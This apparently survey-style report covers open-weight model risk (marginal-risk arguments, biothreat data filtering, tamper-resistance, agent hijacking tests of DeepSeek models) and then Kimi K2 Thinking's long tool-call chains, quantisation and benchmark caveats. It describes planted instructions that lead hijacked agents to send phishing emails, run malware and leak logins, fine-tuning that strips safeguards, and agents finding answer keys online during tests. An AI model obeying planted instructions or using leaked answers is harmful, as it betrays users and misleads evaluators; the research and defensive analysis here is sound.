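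Wallace and colleagues raise the same problem and reply that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, as OpenAI did when it checked gpt-oss against the High threshold. In the example, a fixed limit of 80 would stop the eighth release however small the step. This answers the objection in principle, but outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is keeping to an unpublished limit, and OpenAI had not published its own. Competition can also lead a developer to relax its limit. Williams and colleagues quote a clause in OpenAI's safety framework that allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

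Another remedy is to fix the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts comparison with the technology of about 2023 and comparison with the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which one they use. The matter was still open in 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) noted that organisations had no shared baseline. (A later section covers the release policies proposed that year.)

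How much a new model's release matters for safety depends largely on whether it adds to the existing danger or only gives attackers another way to do the same thing. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first acceptable. This is right about accidents, because the two laboratories' risks add up. It fits deliberate misuse less well, since an attacker who can already download one suitable model may gain nothing from a second.

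Williams and colleagues list three conditions for that to hold: attackers know about the existing model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They find the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A famous company's release could therefore add some risk even if an obscure model already scores as well. The argument was reasonably strong for gpt-oss in August 2025, whose scores were near those of well-known open-weight models and whose estimated worst case was below o3. It does not support a series of releases without a published limit.

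### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from acquiring that knowledge. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how much biology the researchers had removed from the training text.

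The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a second check and went straight into the training data. A small language model then checked the rest and removed those that looked like material on biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

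The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested the models without showing the choices together, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

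The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood all 10,000 steps, over ten times more than models with the best safeguards added after training. The main post-training safeguard in the comparison was *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, although the same fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

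The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that their filters also removed a lot of harmless text, which could have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were small, weak for their size, and not trained as chatbots or agents.

Ten thousand steps is a record but a modest obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors and OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had a million dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps can easily run thousands, but they expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and really dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

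OpenAI had less success with filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused an earlier model's filters for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well in biology. Removing half of the data on a subject may leave enough to learn it from, though OpenAI gives too little detail about its filters to be sure.

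Filtering has a more serious limit for thinking agents, because a model with a search tool can look up what was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the context window. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. OpenAI's test supports the concern about search, as Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser.

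O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the dangerous text is easy to find, a person could read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps. A model may also search better in a subject it knows, as human experts do, but nobody had tested this on large models. Filtering could therefore still slow an agent down on a long task, where it has to know what to look for and spot mistakes in what it reads.

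Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This problem arose again when Moonshot AI removed hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026.

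### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

The tests described so far concern people who misuse a model. Agents can also endanger their own users, because they read text written by strangers. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or code repository that an agent may read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's email when one message contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to the attacker. The model has to recognise that this instruction does not come from the user.

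The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek's models for this weakness. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) covers R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1, and four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were still on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

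CAISI also tried a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get around refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. For a model that anyone can download, this difference matters less than the one in hijacking, because a person who wants harmful answers from a private copy can fine-tune the refusals away, however well they resist jailbreaks. Users have good reason to keep a defence against hijacking, and those running a private copy have no outside host to add filters if that defence is weak. By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so the number of people exposed was probably growing.

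NIST presented these findings in political terms. Its announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". This framing is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests, although it would be hard to produce a twelvefold difference by presentation alone. The results also depend on the attacks used. CAISI had advised that hijacking tests must keep adapting, since a system that resists known attacks may be vulnerable to new ones.

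Developers can improve an open-weight model's resistance to hijacking before release, so open weights are not the cause of this weakness. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, to give text from tools the lowest authority. CAISI later found signs that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

### Sixteen open problems

Many of the gaps in these tests appear in Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a research agenda with 22 authors from universities, companies, non-profit organisations and AISI. It lists 16 problems in five areas:

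| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which kinds of harm filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; how the content of training data leads to particular abilities |
| Training methods | Removing knowledge so that fine-tuning cannot restore it; implanting false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; making models resist using harmful text they retrieve |
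| Tampering tests | Common benchmarks; which modifications a worst-case test should include; how to find the most effective attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How easily attackers could reconstruct the parts of a model that a developer keeps back; how to make such split models fast enough; whether encryption or locking a model to certain hardware is practical |
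| Tracing models | Identifying marks that survive modification; working out which model came from which; proving how a developer trained a model |

The problems with training methods seem furthest from being solved. Developers of new defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards expensive. They are not sure that even this is possible, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

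Worst-case tests also need improvement. Most of them, including OpenAI's, rely on fine-tuning, but merging a model with another, deleting parts of it or compressing it can also weaken its safeguards. A defence that holds against one kind of change may fail against another, and testing every combination would be impractical. Without shared tests, a developer could also add superficial safeguards that do well only on the test it chose.

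Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation, to see what developers had reported about safety. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. None mentioned training against tampering, releasing the model in stages or tracing its copies, though they may have done some of this without reporting it. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning.

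## How Kimi K2 Thinking sustains hundreds of tool calls, November 2025

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The company started with Kimi K2, which called tools well but answered without long reasoning, and trained it to reason between calls. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. According to the model card, earlier models degrade after 30 to 50 calls.

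### Why long chains fail

Suppose a task takes 300 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing the task is p³⁰⁰, which is about 5% if p is 0.99 and 74% if p is 0.999.

| Success per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% | 34 steps |
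| 99% | 74% | 37% | 5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing a task falls to s at ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right has an even chance of completing a 34-step task, which is within the range where Moonshot says earlier models degraded. To have the same chance at 300 steps, it would have to get 99.77% right. An agent that scores less than two percentage points higher on a single-step test can therefore complete tasks almost nine times as long at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is why short tests make progress look slower than it is.

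### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

Agents undo many of their mistakes, whereas the calculation assumes they can undo none. A search agent that opens the wrong page can go back, and a coding agent that breaks a program can read the error message and edit the code again. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined transcripts of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat the failed action.

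Agents use extra steps to repair their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, so a long run may reflect failures as much as endurance. Some mistakes also can't be undone. In that paper's main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and only two of them changed anything outside its own workspace. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

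The calculation also assumes that p stays the same from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

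To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Kimi K2, the model Moonshot started from, was almost perfect at turn 100 when its history was free of errors, but got worse as the researchers added them. The accuracy of Qwen3 versions that reason before answering held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning between steps helps with long tasks, although adding up numbers is much simpler than research on the web.

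Results from whole tasks are harder to interpret. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need for the task. This is the same calculation with minutes in place of steps. If the risk were constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR found them to be only a quarter to a sixth as long, so success falls more gradually with length than it would under a constant risk. Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

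*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that this conclusion does not follow from the data, because tasks also differ in difficulty. If an agent gets 98% of steps right on half of all tasks and 99.9% on the other half, it will complete 76% of 30-step tasks and 37% of 300-step tasks. Someone who fitted a single constant risk to the 30-step result would expect only 6% at 300 steps. They might then think the agent grows more reliable as it works, even though its risk of error at each step is constant within each task.

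Zhao then ran four experiments on two open-weight reasoning models, comparing each task with a version that had twice as many steps. In every experiment, the models were less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared, when the task was longer. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the model had to consult. So a step can become harder just because it belongs to a longer task, before any errors have built up, and reasoning did not prevent this.

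### Reasoning between the calls

Moonshot describes K2 Thinking as "end-to-end trained to interleave chain-of-thought reasoning with function calls". "End-to-end" suggests that Moonshot trained the model on whole trajectories, so that a reward for the final result shaped both the reasoning and the calls. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training methods and data as undisclosed.

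Moonshot's main example is a doctoral-level mathematics problem, which the model solved in 23 interleaved rounds of reasoning and tool calls. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* describes how the model looked up relevant literature and ran calculations. In another demonstration, the model searched several sources and identified Jimmy Gary Jr. from clues about his college degree, his career in American professional football and his roles in films and television. An agent cannot write all its queries for such a task in advance, since many depend on names it has yet to find.

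Interleaving may be unnecessary when the steps are clear from the start. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that chose one call at a time with agents that planned all their calls first and changed the plan only when something went wrong. On well-defined questions about data, choosing one call at a time was not consistently more accurate, and it used far more tokens. According to the paper, this approach may still be better for exploratory work, which Moonshot built K2 Thinking to do.

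Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* notes that long runs of tool calls were already fairly standard in closed models such as OpenAI's o3, and that Anthropic's Claude was the best-known model to reason between calls. It adds that such behaviour emerges naturally when developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that require searching. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss could already reason between calls, and MiniMax M2 had come out with interleaved reasoning three days before K2 Thinking. Moonshot added longer runs, in a model that anyone could download.

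Moonshot calls this test-time scaling of both reasoning tokens and tool calls. A model that reasons for longer is more likely to notice that a result is wrong or irrelevant, and additional tool calls let it collect more evidence and recover from dead ends.

Extra calls eventually stop helping. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, on professional work with desktop software. The model had finished 17.0% of the tasks by step 25, 34.3% by step 100 and only 35.7% by step 181. It finished no more after step 200, although it was allowed 300.

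Extra reasoning takes many tokens. K2 Thinking used 140 million to complete a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, more than any other model the firm had tested and nearly twice as many as OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex.

Moonshot's claim of stable behaviour over 200 to 300 calls is difficult to check, because the model card does not show how success changes with the number of calls. *KLong* (2026) offers some outside evidence from PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research. K2 Thinking averaged 51.3%, the highest score among the open-weight models that *KLong* compared with its own, but well below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 69.8%.

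Moonshot AI's developer guide, *Using Thinking Models*, says to send all of K2 Thinking's earlier reasoning back to the model, as with Kimi K3. This may weaken the protection against self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models ignored their past errors partly because the harness deleted earlier reasoning, so each turn started fresh. K2 Thinking rereads its earlier reasoning, including any errors, and nobody has shown that it ignores those errors as well as the Qwen3 models did.

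### Fitting a long run into the context window

For its own tests Moonshot set a maximum number of steps and a maximum amount of reasoning for each step. It gave the model more room to think on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and more steps on web searches:

| | Humanity's Last Exam | Web search tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum steps | 120 | 300 |
| Maximum reasoning tokens per step | 48,000 | 24,000 |
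| Maximum reasoning tokens in total | 5.76 million | 7.2 million |
| Total divided by the 256,000-token window | 22.5 | 28 |
| Average tokens per step that would fit in the window | 2,133 | 853 |

The totals are upper limits, and no run could come near them if the harness kept all the reasoning, as Moonshot advises. At 24,000 tokens a step, reasoning alone would fill the context window during the eleventh step. The high per-step limit lets the model reason at length on a few difficult steps, provided it is brief on most others.

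Tool results take up space too, so Moonshot's harness hid the earlier ones whenever the window filled. If each step of a search adds 500 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token result, the window fills after about 102 steps. Hiding the results leaves about 51,000 tokens of reasoning and room for 82 more steps. The harness has to clear the results again at about steps 184 and 250, freeing less space each time because the reasoning keeps growing. The run then reaches step 300, by which point its reasoning and results total 750,000 tokens, almost three times what the window holds.

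Hiding earlier tool results removes evidence the model may need later. If the model opened a page at step 40 and wrote "the degree matches", that remark stays in context after the page is hidden. At step 200 the model cannot check whether it misread the page, or look for a detail that seemed unimportant earlier, without opening the page again. The record of its calls lets it do so, but this takes another step, and the model must first detect the need. A wrong figure copied into the reasoning is more dangerous, because it stays in view after the source that would have exposed the error is hidden.

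In practice the loss often seems tolerable. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared hiding old tool outputs with having a model summarise them, on software engineering tasks. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder solved 54.8% of the tasks with hidden outputs and 53.8% with summaries, and hiding was consistently cheapest. The loss may matter less in programming than in other work, because an agent can reopen a file or rerun a test at any time.

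Clearing old material can improve web searches even when the context window has plenty of room left. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models, though not K2 Thinking, and found that they often gave up long before their windows were full. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, 58% of runs by Z.AI's GLM-4.7 ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had treated as uncertain in its reasoning. Telling it to continue made almost no difference. When the harness discarded all but the latest tool result once the record reached 32,000 tokens, that share fell to 34%. Accuracy rose from 34% to 46%, and the average number of tool calls rose from 28 to 46.

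Xia and colleagues attribute this to the traces of failed searches, which make a model more likely to stop as they accumulate. If K2 Thinking behaves the same way, Moonshot's harness probably hid tool results too late, because it waited until the context window was full. It also hid only the tool results, so the model could still read its own remarks about every failed search.

Other developers have removed more of the record. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a method that discards the whole history of tool calls when the record reaches 80% of the context window. With this method, DeepSeek's model scored 67.6 on BrowseComp, about the same as when it ran several attempts in parallel, but in far fewer steps. However, the model may repeat searches that have already failed. Z.AI's *GLM-5* (2026) combines the two approaches, hiding all but the most recent results and discarding the whole history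 if the record still grows too long.

*CTXAgent* (2026) lets the model decide what to condense. From time to time, its harness shows the model a list of old tool results, and the model writes a one-line note to replace each result it has finished using. When a larger piece of work is complete, the model can replace that whole stretch with a summary. The harness archives the tool results from that stretch and gives the model an index for retrieving them. This addresses the problem of lost evidence, as long as the model retrieves the originals when it needs them.

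### Heavy Mode

Moonshot also reported scores for Heavy Mode, in which the harness runs eight trajectories on the same question at once and the model then reviews the outputs and writes a final answer. This takes roughly eight times the computation and raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 44.9% to 51.0%.

Running parallel attempts can help with long chains less than making each step more reliable. An agent with a 99% success rate per step finishes a 300-step task 5% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% would raise the success rate of a single attempt to 74%. The eight attempts also come from the same model, so they may share a misunderstanding, and the model still has to recognise a correct answer among them. Sinha and colleagues found that taking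 a majority vote among parallel attempts only slightly increased the length of task that models could complete.

How the answers are combined therefore matters. Xia and colleagues improved majority voting by first discarding attempts in which the model had given up or expressed doubt. This raised the average accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on three search tests from 64.9% to 69.4%. Moonshot says only that K2 Thinking combines its attempts "reflectively", which may involve something similar.

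Each of the eight trajectories works on the whole question, whereas the agent swarms in Moonshot AI's next model, *Kimi K2.5*, divide a task into parts.

### Four-bit weights

Like Kimi K2, K2 Thinking has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Its download is much smaller, at 594 gigabytes compared with 1.03 terabytes for K2, because Moonshot stored most of the weights in four bits each instead of about eight. A trillion four-bit numbers take up 500 gigabytes. The rest of the file consists of scaling factors and the parts of the network that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

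*Quantisation* means storing weights with fewer bits. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes a version in which software divides the weights into groups of 32 and rounds each weight to one of 15 evenly spaced values. The largest weight in the group sets the spacing. If that weight is 0.70, the allowed values run from −0.7 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2.

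Such errors slightly change the probability of every token the model writes. This rarely matters in a short answer. But a reasoning model writes far more, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, so one bad choice can misdirect everything after it. Suppose rounding causes a harmful change once in every 100,000 tokens. It would affect 0.5% of 500-token answers, but 21% of 24,000-token reasoning steps and 92% of records that fill the 256,000-token window. Like the earlier calculation for long chains, this one is too pessimistic because the model can sometimes correct itself. But it shows why Moonshot warns that quantisation often substantially reduces the performance of thinking models.

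Moonshot's remedy was *quantisation-aware training*. Developers usually round the weights after training, when the model can no longer adapt to the errors. Moonshot simulated the rounding during the stages of training that follow pre-training. In LMSYS's reconstruction, the training software keeps a precise copy of each weight but rounds it whenever the model produces text, so 0.234 acts as 0.2. If the answer is poor, the software adjusts the precise copy. A tiny change to 0.234 still gives 0.2 and seems to have no effect, so the software calculates the adjustment as if no rounding had taken place. After many small adjustments, the precise weight may pass 0.25, and the rounded weight then becomes 0.3.

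LMSYS, which develops open software for running language models, tried the method on K2 Thinking and a smaller Qwen3 model. When rounding was simulated in training and applied in use, scores on the AIME mathematics contest closely followed those from 16-bit weights. In a separate comparison, training without the simulation produced errors that grew during training. Training with the simulation but then using unrounded weights also made the results worse, because the weights had adapted to rounding.

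Moonshot describes its own quantisation as "lossless" and reports about twice the speed. The LMSYS results support the "lossless" claim for contest mathematics, but they do not show whether small errors build up over hundreds of tool calls. Scores for a 16-bit version would settle this, but Moonshot gives none. It ran all its published tests on the four-bit model, so the scores apply to the version that people download. Moonshot used quantisation-aware training again for Kimi K3.

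Four-bit weights also made reinforcement learning easier. The model has to generate a very large number of attempts during this training, and LMSYS found that the smaller weights let K2 Thinking do so on one server instead of two, which removed the slow traffic between servers. According to Interconnects, this was probably one reason for choosing four-bit weights, along with making the model more practical to serve to users.

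The reduction also made it possible to run the model without a data centre. Willison reported that the programmer Awni Hannun ran it on two Mac Studio desktops, each with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, one 24,000-token step would take 27 minutes, and the full budget of 7.2 million tokens would take more than five days. Though slow, this setup would let a private user run the model without monitoring by an outside host.

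### Benchmark runs and the chat product

In November 2025, the chat version of K2 Thinking on Moonshot's website had only some of the tools, and allowed fewer rounds of tool calls, than the system behind the published scores. Moonshot set these limits to keep the service fast and warned that chatting might not reproduce the results. It promised a full agentic mode later.

The harness controls the step count, the reasoning budget and the handling of old results, so anyone who downloaded the weights could set the limits as high as they liked. They also had to supply a harness and tools as good as Moonshot's. According to Interconnects, companies hosting open-weight models were already having trouble with tool calls and would have to work hard to support K2 Thinking precisely.

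## What Kimi K2 Thinking's benchmark scores measured

Four of the scores that Moonshot AI published with Kimi K2 Thinking came from tasks that need repeated tool calls:

| Benchmark | Score | Tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 44.9% | The text-only questions, 2,158 of 2,500 | A judging model finds that the answer matches the key |
| BrowseComp | 60.2% | 1,266 questions | A judging model finds that the answer matches the key |
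| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3% | 500 bugs in Python projects | The repaired program passes tests the agent has not seen |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.1% | 80 jobs on a command line | The machine ends up in a state that passes the task's tests |

Moonshot ran all four tests itself and described many of the settings in footnotes to its announcement. On the exam, some of those settings changed the score by more than K2 Thinking's lead over its rivals.

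### Humanity's Last Exam

Academics and other specialists wrote the exam's 2,500 questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the answers as known and easy to verify, but hard to look up quickly. One question is how many paired tendons a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Some questions include images, which K2 Thinking can't read, so Moonshot used only the text questions. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 45% of these as mathematics. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need an exact short answer.

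The organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer, so early scores were low partly by design. They did not filter the questions against models released later. Phan and colleagues say a high score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. It would not show that a model can choose a worthwhile problem or work on one whose answer nobody knows.

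K2 Thinking scored 23.9% without tools, so search, a browser and Python added 21 points. The questions are hard to answer with a quick search, but an agent with 120 steps can do much more. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran several later models in the same harness and found that tools added only 5.8 to 9 points on the exam for three of them, including Moonshot's own Kimi K2.6. It counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, which rewards guessing without tools and may explain part of the difference.

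Moonshot had OpenAI's o3-mini decide whether each answer matched the answer key, using the exam's official instructions. A simple text comparison would fail because the same answer can take several forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Using another company's model avoided the risk that K2 Thinking would favour its own answers. The answers are short, so the judge probably had little effect on the score. Misjudging one answer in every 100 could change the score by at most one point.

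The choice of questions mattered more. For its rivals, Moonshot quoted published scores where it could and ran its own tests where it could not. On this exam the results were:

| Model, with tools | Full exam, developer's score | Text questions, developer's score | Text questions, Moonshot's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | 44.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 35.2% | – | 41.7% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 38.6% | 41.0% | 38.6% |

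K2 Thinking's 44.9% is 9.7 points above OpenAI's published 35.2%, but the lead was only 3.2 points when Moonshot tested both models on the same questions. Grok 4 scored 2.4 points lower on the text questions in Moonshot's test than in xAI's. Results from different testers can vary much more than this. On IMO-AnswerBench, a test of olympiad mathematics, GPT-5 scored 65.6 in the paper that introduced the benchmark and 76 when Moonshot ran it again. Given this variation, a three-point lead is too small to establish which model is better at the exam.

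### Answers on the open web

*Contamination* means a model has had access to a test's answers. The answers may have been in its training data, or an agent may find them on the web while taking the test. The exam's public questions and answers are on Hugging Face. Moonshot blocked the site during testing and reported that K2 Thinking would otherwise have scored 51.3%.

The 6.4-point difference amounts to about 138 questions. Moonshot does not say for how many of them the model found the answer key. Hugging Face also hosts pages about research papers and other legitimate research material, so leaked answers may not explain the whole gain. But the gain is twice K2 Thinking's lead over GPT-5, so a developer that left the site open could easily have claimed a decisive win.

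The 44.9% may still include some leaked answers, because blocking one site does not remove copies from code repositories, forums or papers that print sample questions. Researchers can check for this by reading the trajectories. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) studies leakage on six sets of medical questions, including those in Humanity's Last Exam. Its main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, partly because researchers can inspect that agent's queries, the pages it visits and its reasoning. Anyone able to run K2 Thinking could record the same information. Phan and colleagues also keep a private set of questions, whose answers an agent can't find on the web, to detect models fitted too closely to the public ones.

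### BrowseComp and its human baseline

OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 as a test of finding obscure facts online. One question asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks directly to the audience, received help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer, Plastic Man, is easy to check, but finding it may require going through many candidates.

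*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that one rule for writing the questions required that another person be unable to answer each one within ten minutes. This rule made a low human score likely.

Moonshot says K2 Thinking's 60.2% significantly outperformed "the human baseline of 29.2%". To get that baseline, OpenAI asked the people who wrote the questions to try one another's without an AI assistant. They could give up on a question after two hours. The 29.2% is the share of questions they answered, 367 of 1,255, but only 317 of those answers matched the key. They would have scored about 25% if they had been marked the same way as a model.

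The baseline therefore measures how often a capable searcher, working alone on an unfamiliar subject, reached an answer before giving up. It does not represent librarians, investigators or experts in the subject. K2 Thinking could take up to 300 steps, and Moonshot mentions no time limit. The comparison is good evidence that the model can keep looking for an obscure fact longer than most people would. BrowseComp leaves out the unclear requests, conflicting sources and answers longer than a name that real research also involves.

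Some of the score may also reflect what the model already knew. *LiveBrowseComp* tested recent models on BrowseComp questions without any tools. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, answered 44.5% correctly in at least one of four attempts, and Kimi K2.6 answered 25.5%. The models may have seen the answers in training, or they may know enough about subjects such as films or football to guess them.

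The researchers then gave the agents a fixed library of documents to search, after removing every document that supported the right answer. All six models did worse than they had without tools. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released after K2 Thinking, fell from 19.7% to 2.8%. This test was harsher than searching the real web, because the library held only irrelevant and misleading documents. Even so, a careful searcher who found nothing useful could have kept their original guess.

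The agents' searches may explain this. More than half of their queries used a name or idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Guessing an answer and then checking it is a sensible way to search, but it works only if the model knows enough to guess well.

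*LiveBrowseComp* tests search without the advantage of memory, using 335 human-written questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%. With tools, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort for both tests. K2 Thinking was not tested, so the results do not show how much of its 60.2% on BrowseComp came from memory, but they suggest that it would score well below 60% on questions about recent events.

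### SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench

Each SWE-bench Verified task gives an agent a bug report and a copy of the project's code from before its maintainers fixed the bug. The 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and almost half come from the web framework Django. After the agent edits the code, the benchmark runs tests that failed before the maintainers' fix and should now pass. It also runs tests that already passed, to check that the agent has not broken anything.

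One task is to fix a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. A function that works out which parts of a combined model are independent gives the wrong result when one combined model sits inside another. The maintainers fixed it by changing one line. The tasks come with time estimates, and about nine in ten should take an experienced engineer less than an hour. METR used these estimates to check its own results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

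A high score shows that an agent can find and repair small, well-described bugs in established Python projects, but the maintainers might not accept the repairs. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the proposed fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. The bug reports and official repairs are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

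Moonshot ran K2 Thinking in a harness it adapted from the open-source SWE-agent. It limited how much of the context window the command line and editor could use, so that one long error log would not crowd out everything else. It also rewrote the system prompt to suit the tasks and averaged the results of five runs. These choices are reasonable and a customer could copy them, but the 71.3% score measures the model and harness together. The setup can matter a great deal, as the earlier Kimi K2 gained 14 points on this benchmark when Moonshot gave it a command line and an editor.

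Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of computer work. In one task, the agent has to build the Linux kernel from source code, add a message that appears at start-up, and run the result in an emulator. Test scripts then check the machine's final state, regardless of the steps the agent took.

For this benchmark, Moonshot used the standard harness, Terminus-2, and took competitors' scores from a public leaderboard that also used it. The 47.1% is therefore the easiest of the four scores to compare with other models' results. However, the benchmark has only 80 tasks, so each is worth 1.25 points. If they are a random sample of such work, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, which is too wide to rank models that score within a few points of each other.

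### CAISI's lower scores

CAISI, the US government centre that had tested DeepSeek's models in September, published its evaluation of K2 Thinking in December 2025. The centre called K2 Thinking the most capable model from a Chinese developer when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and behind the leading American models. K2 Thinking scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's test, about 15 points below Moonshot's figure.

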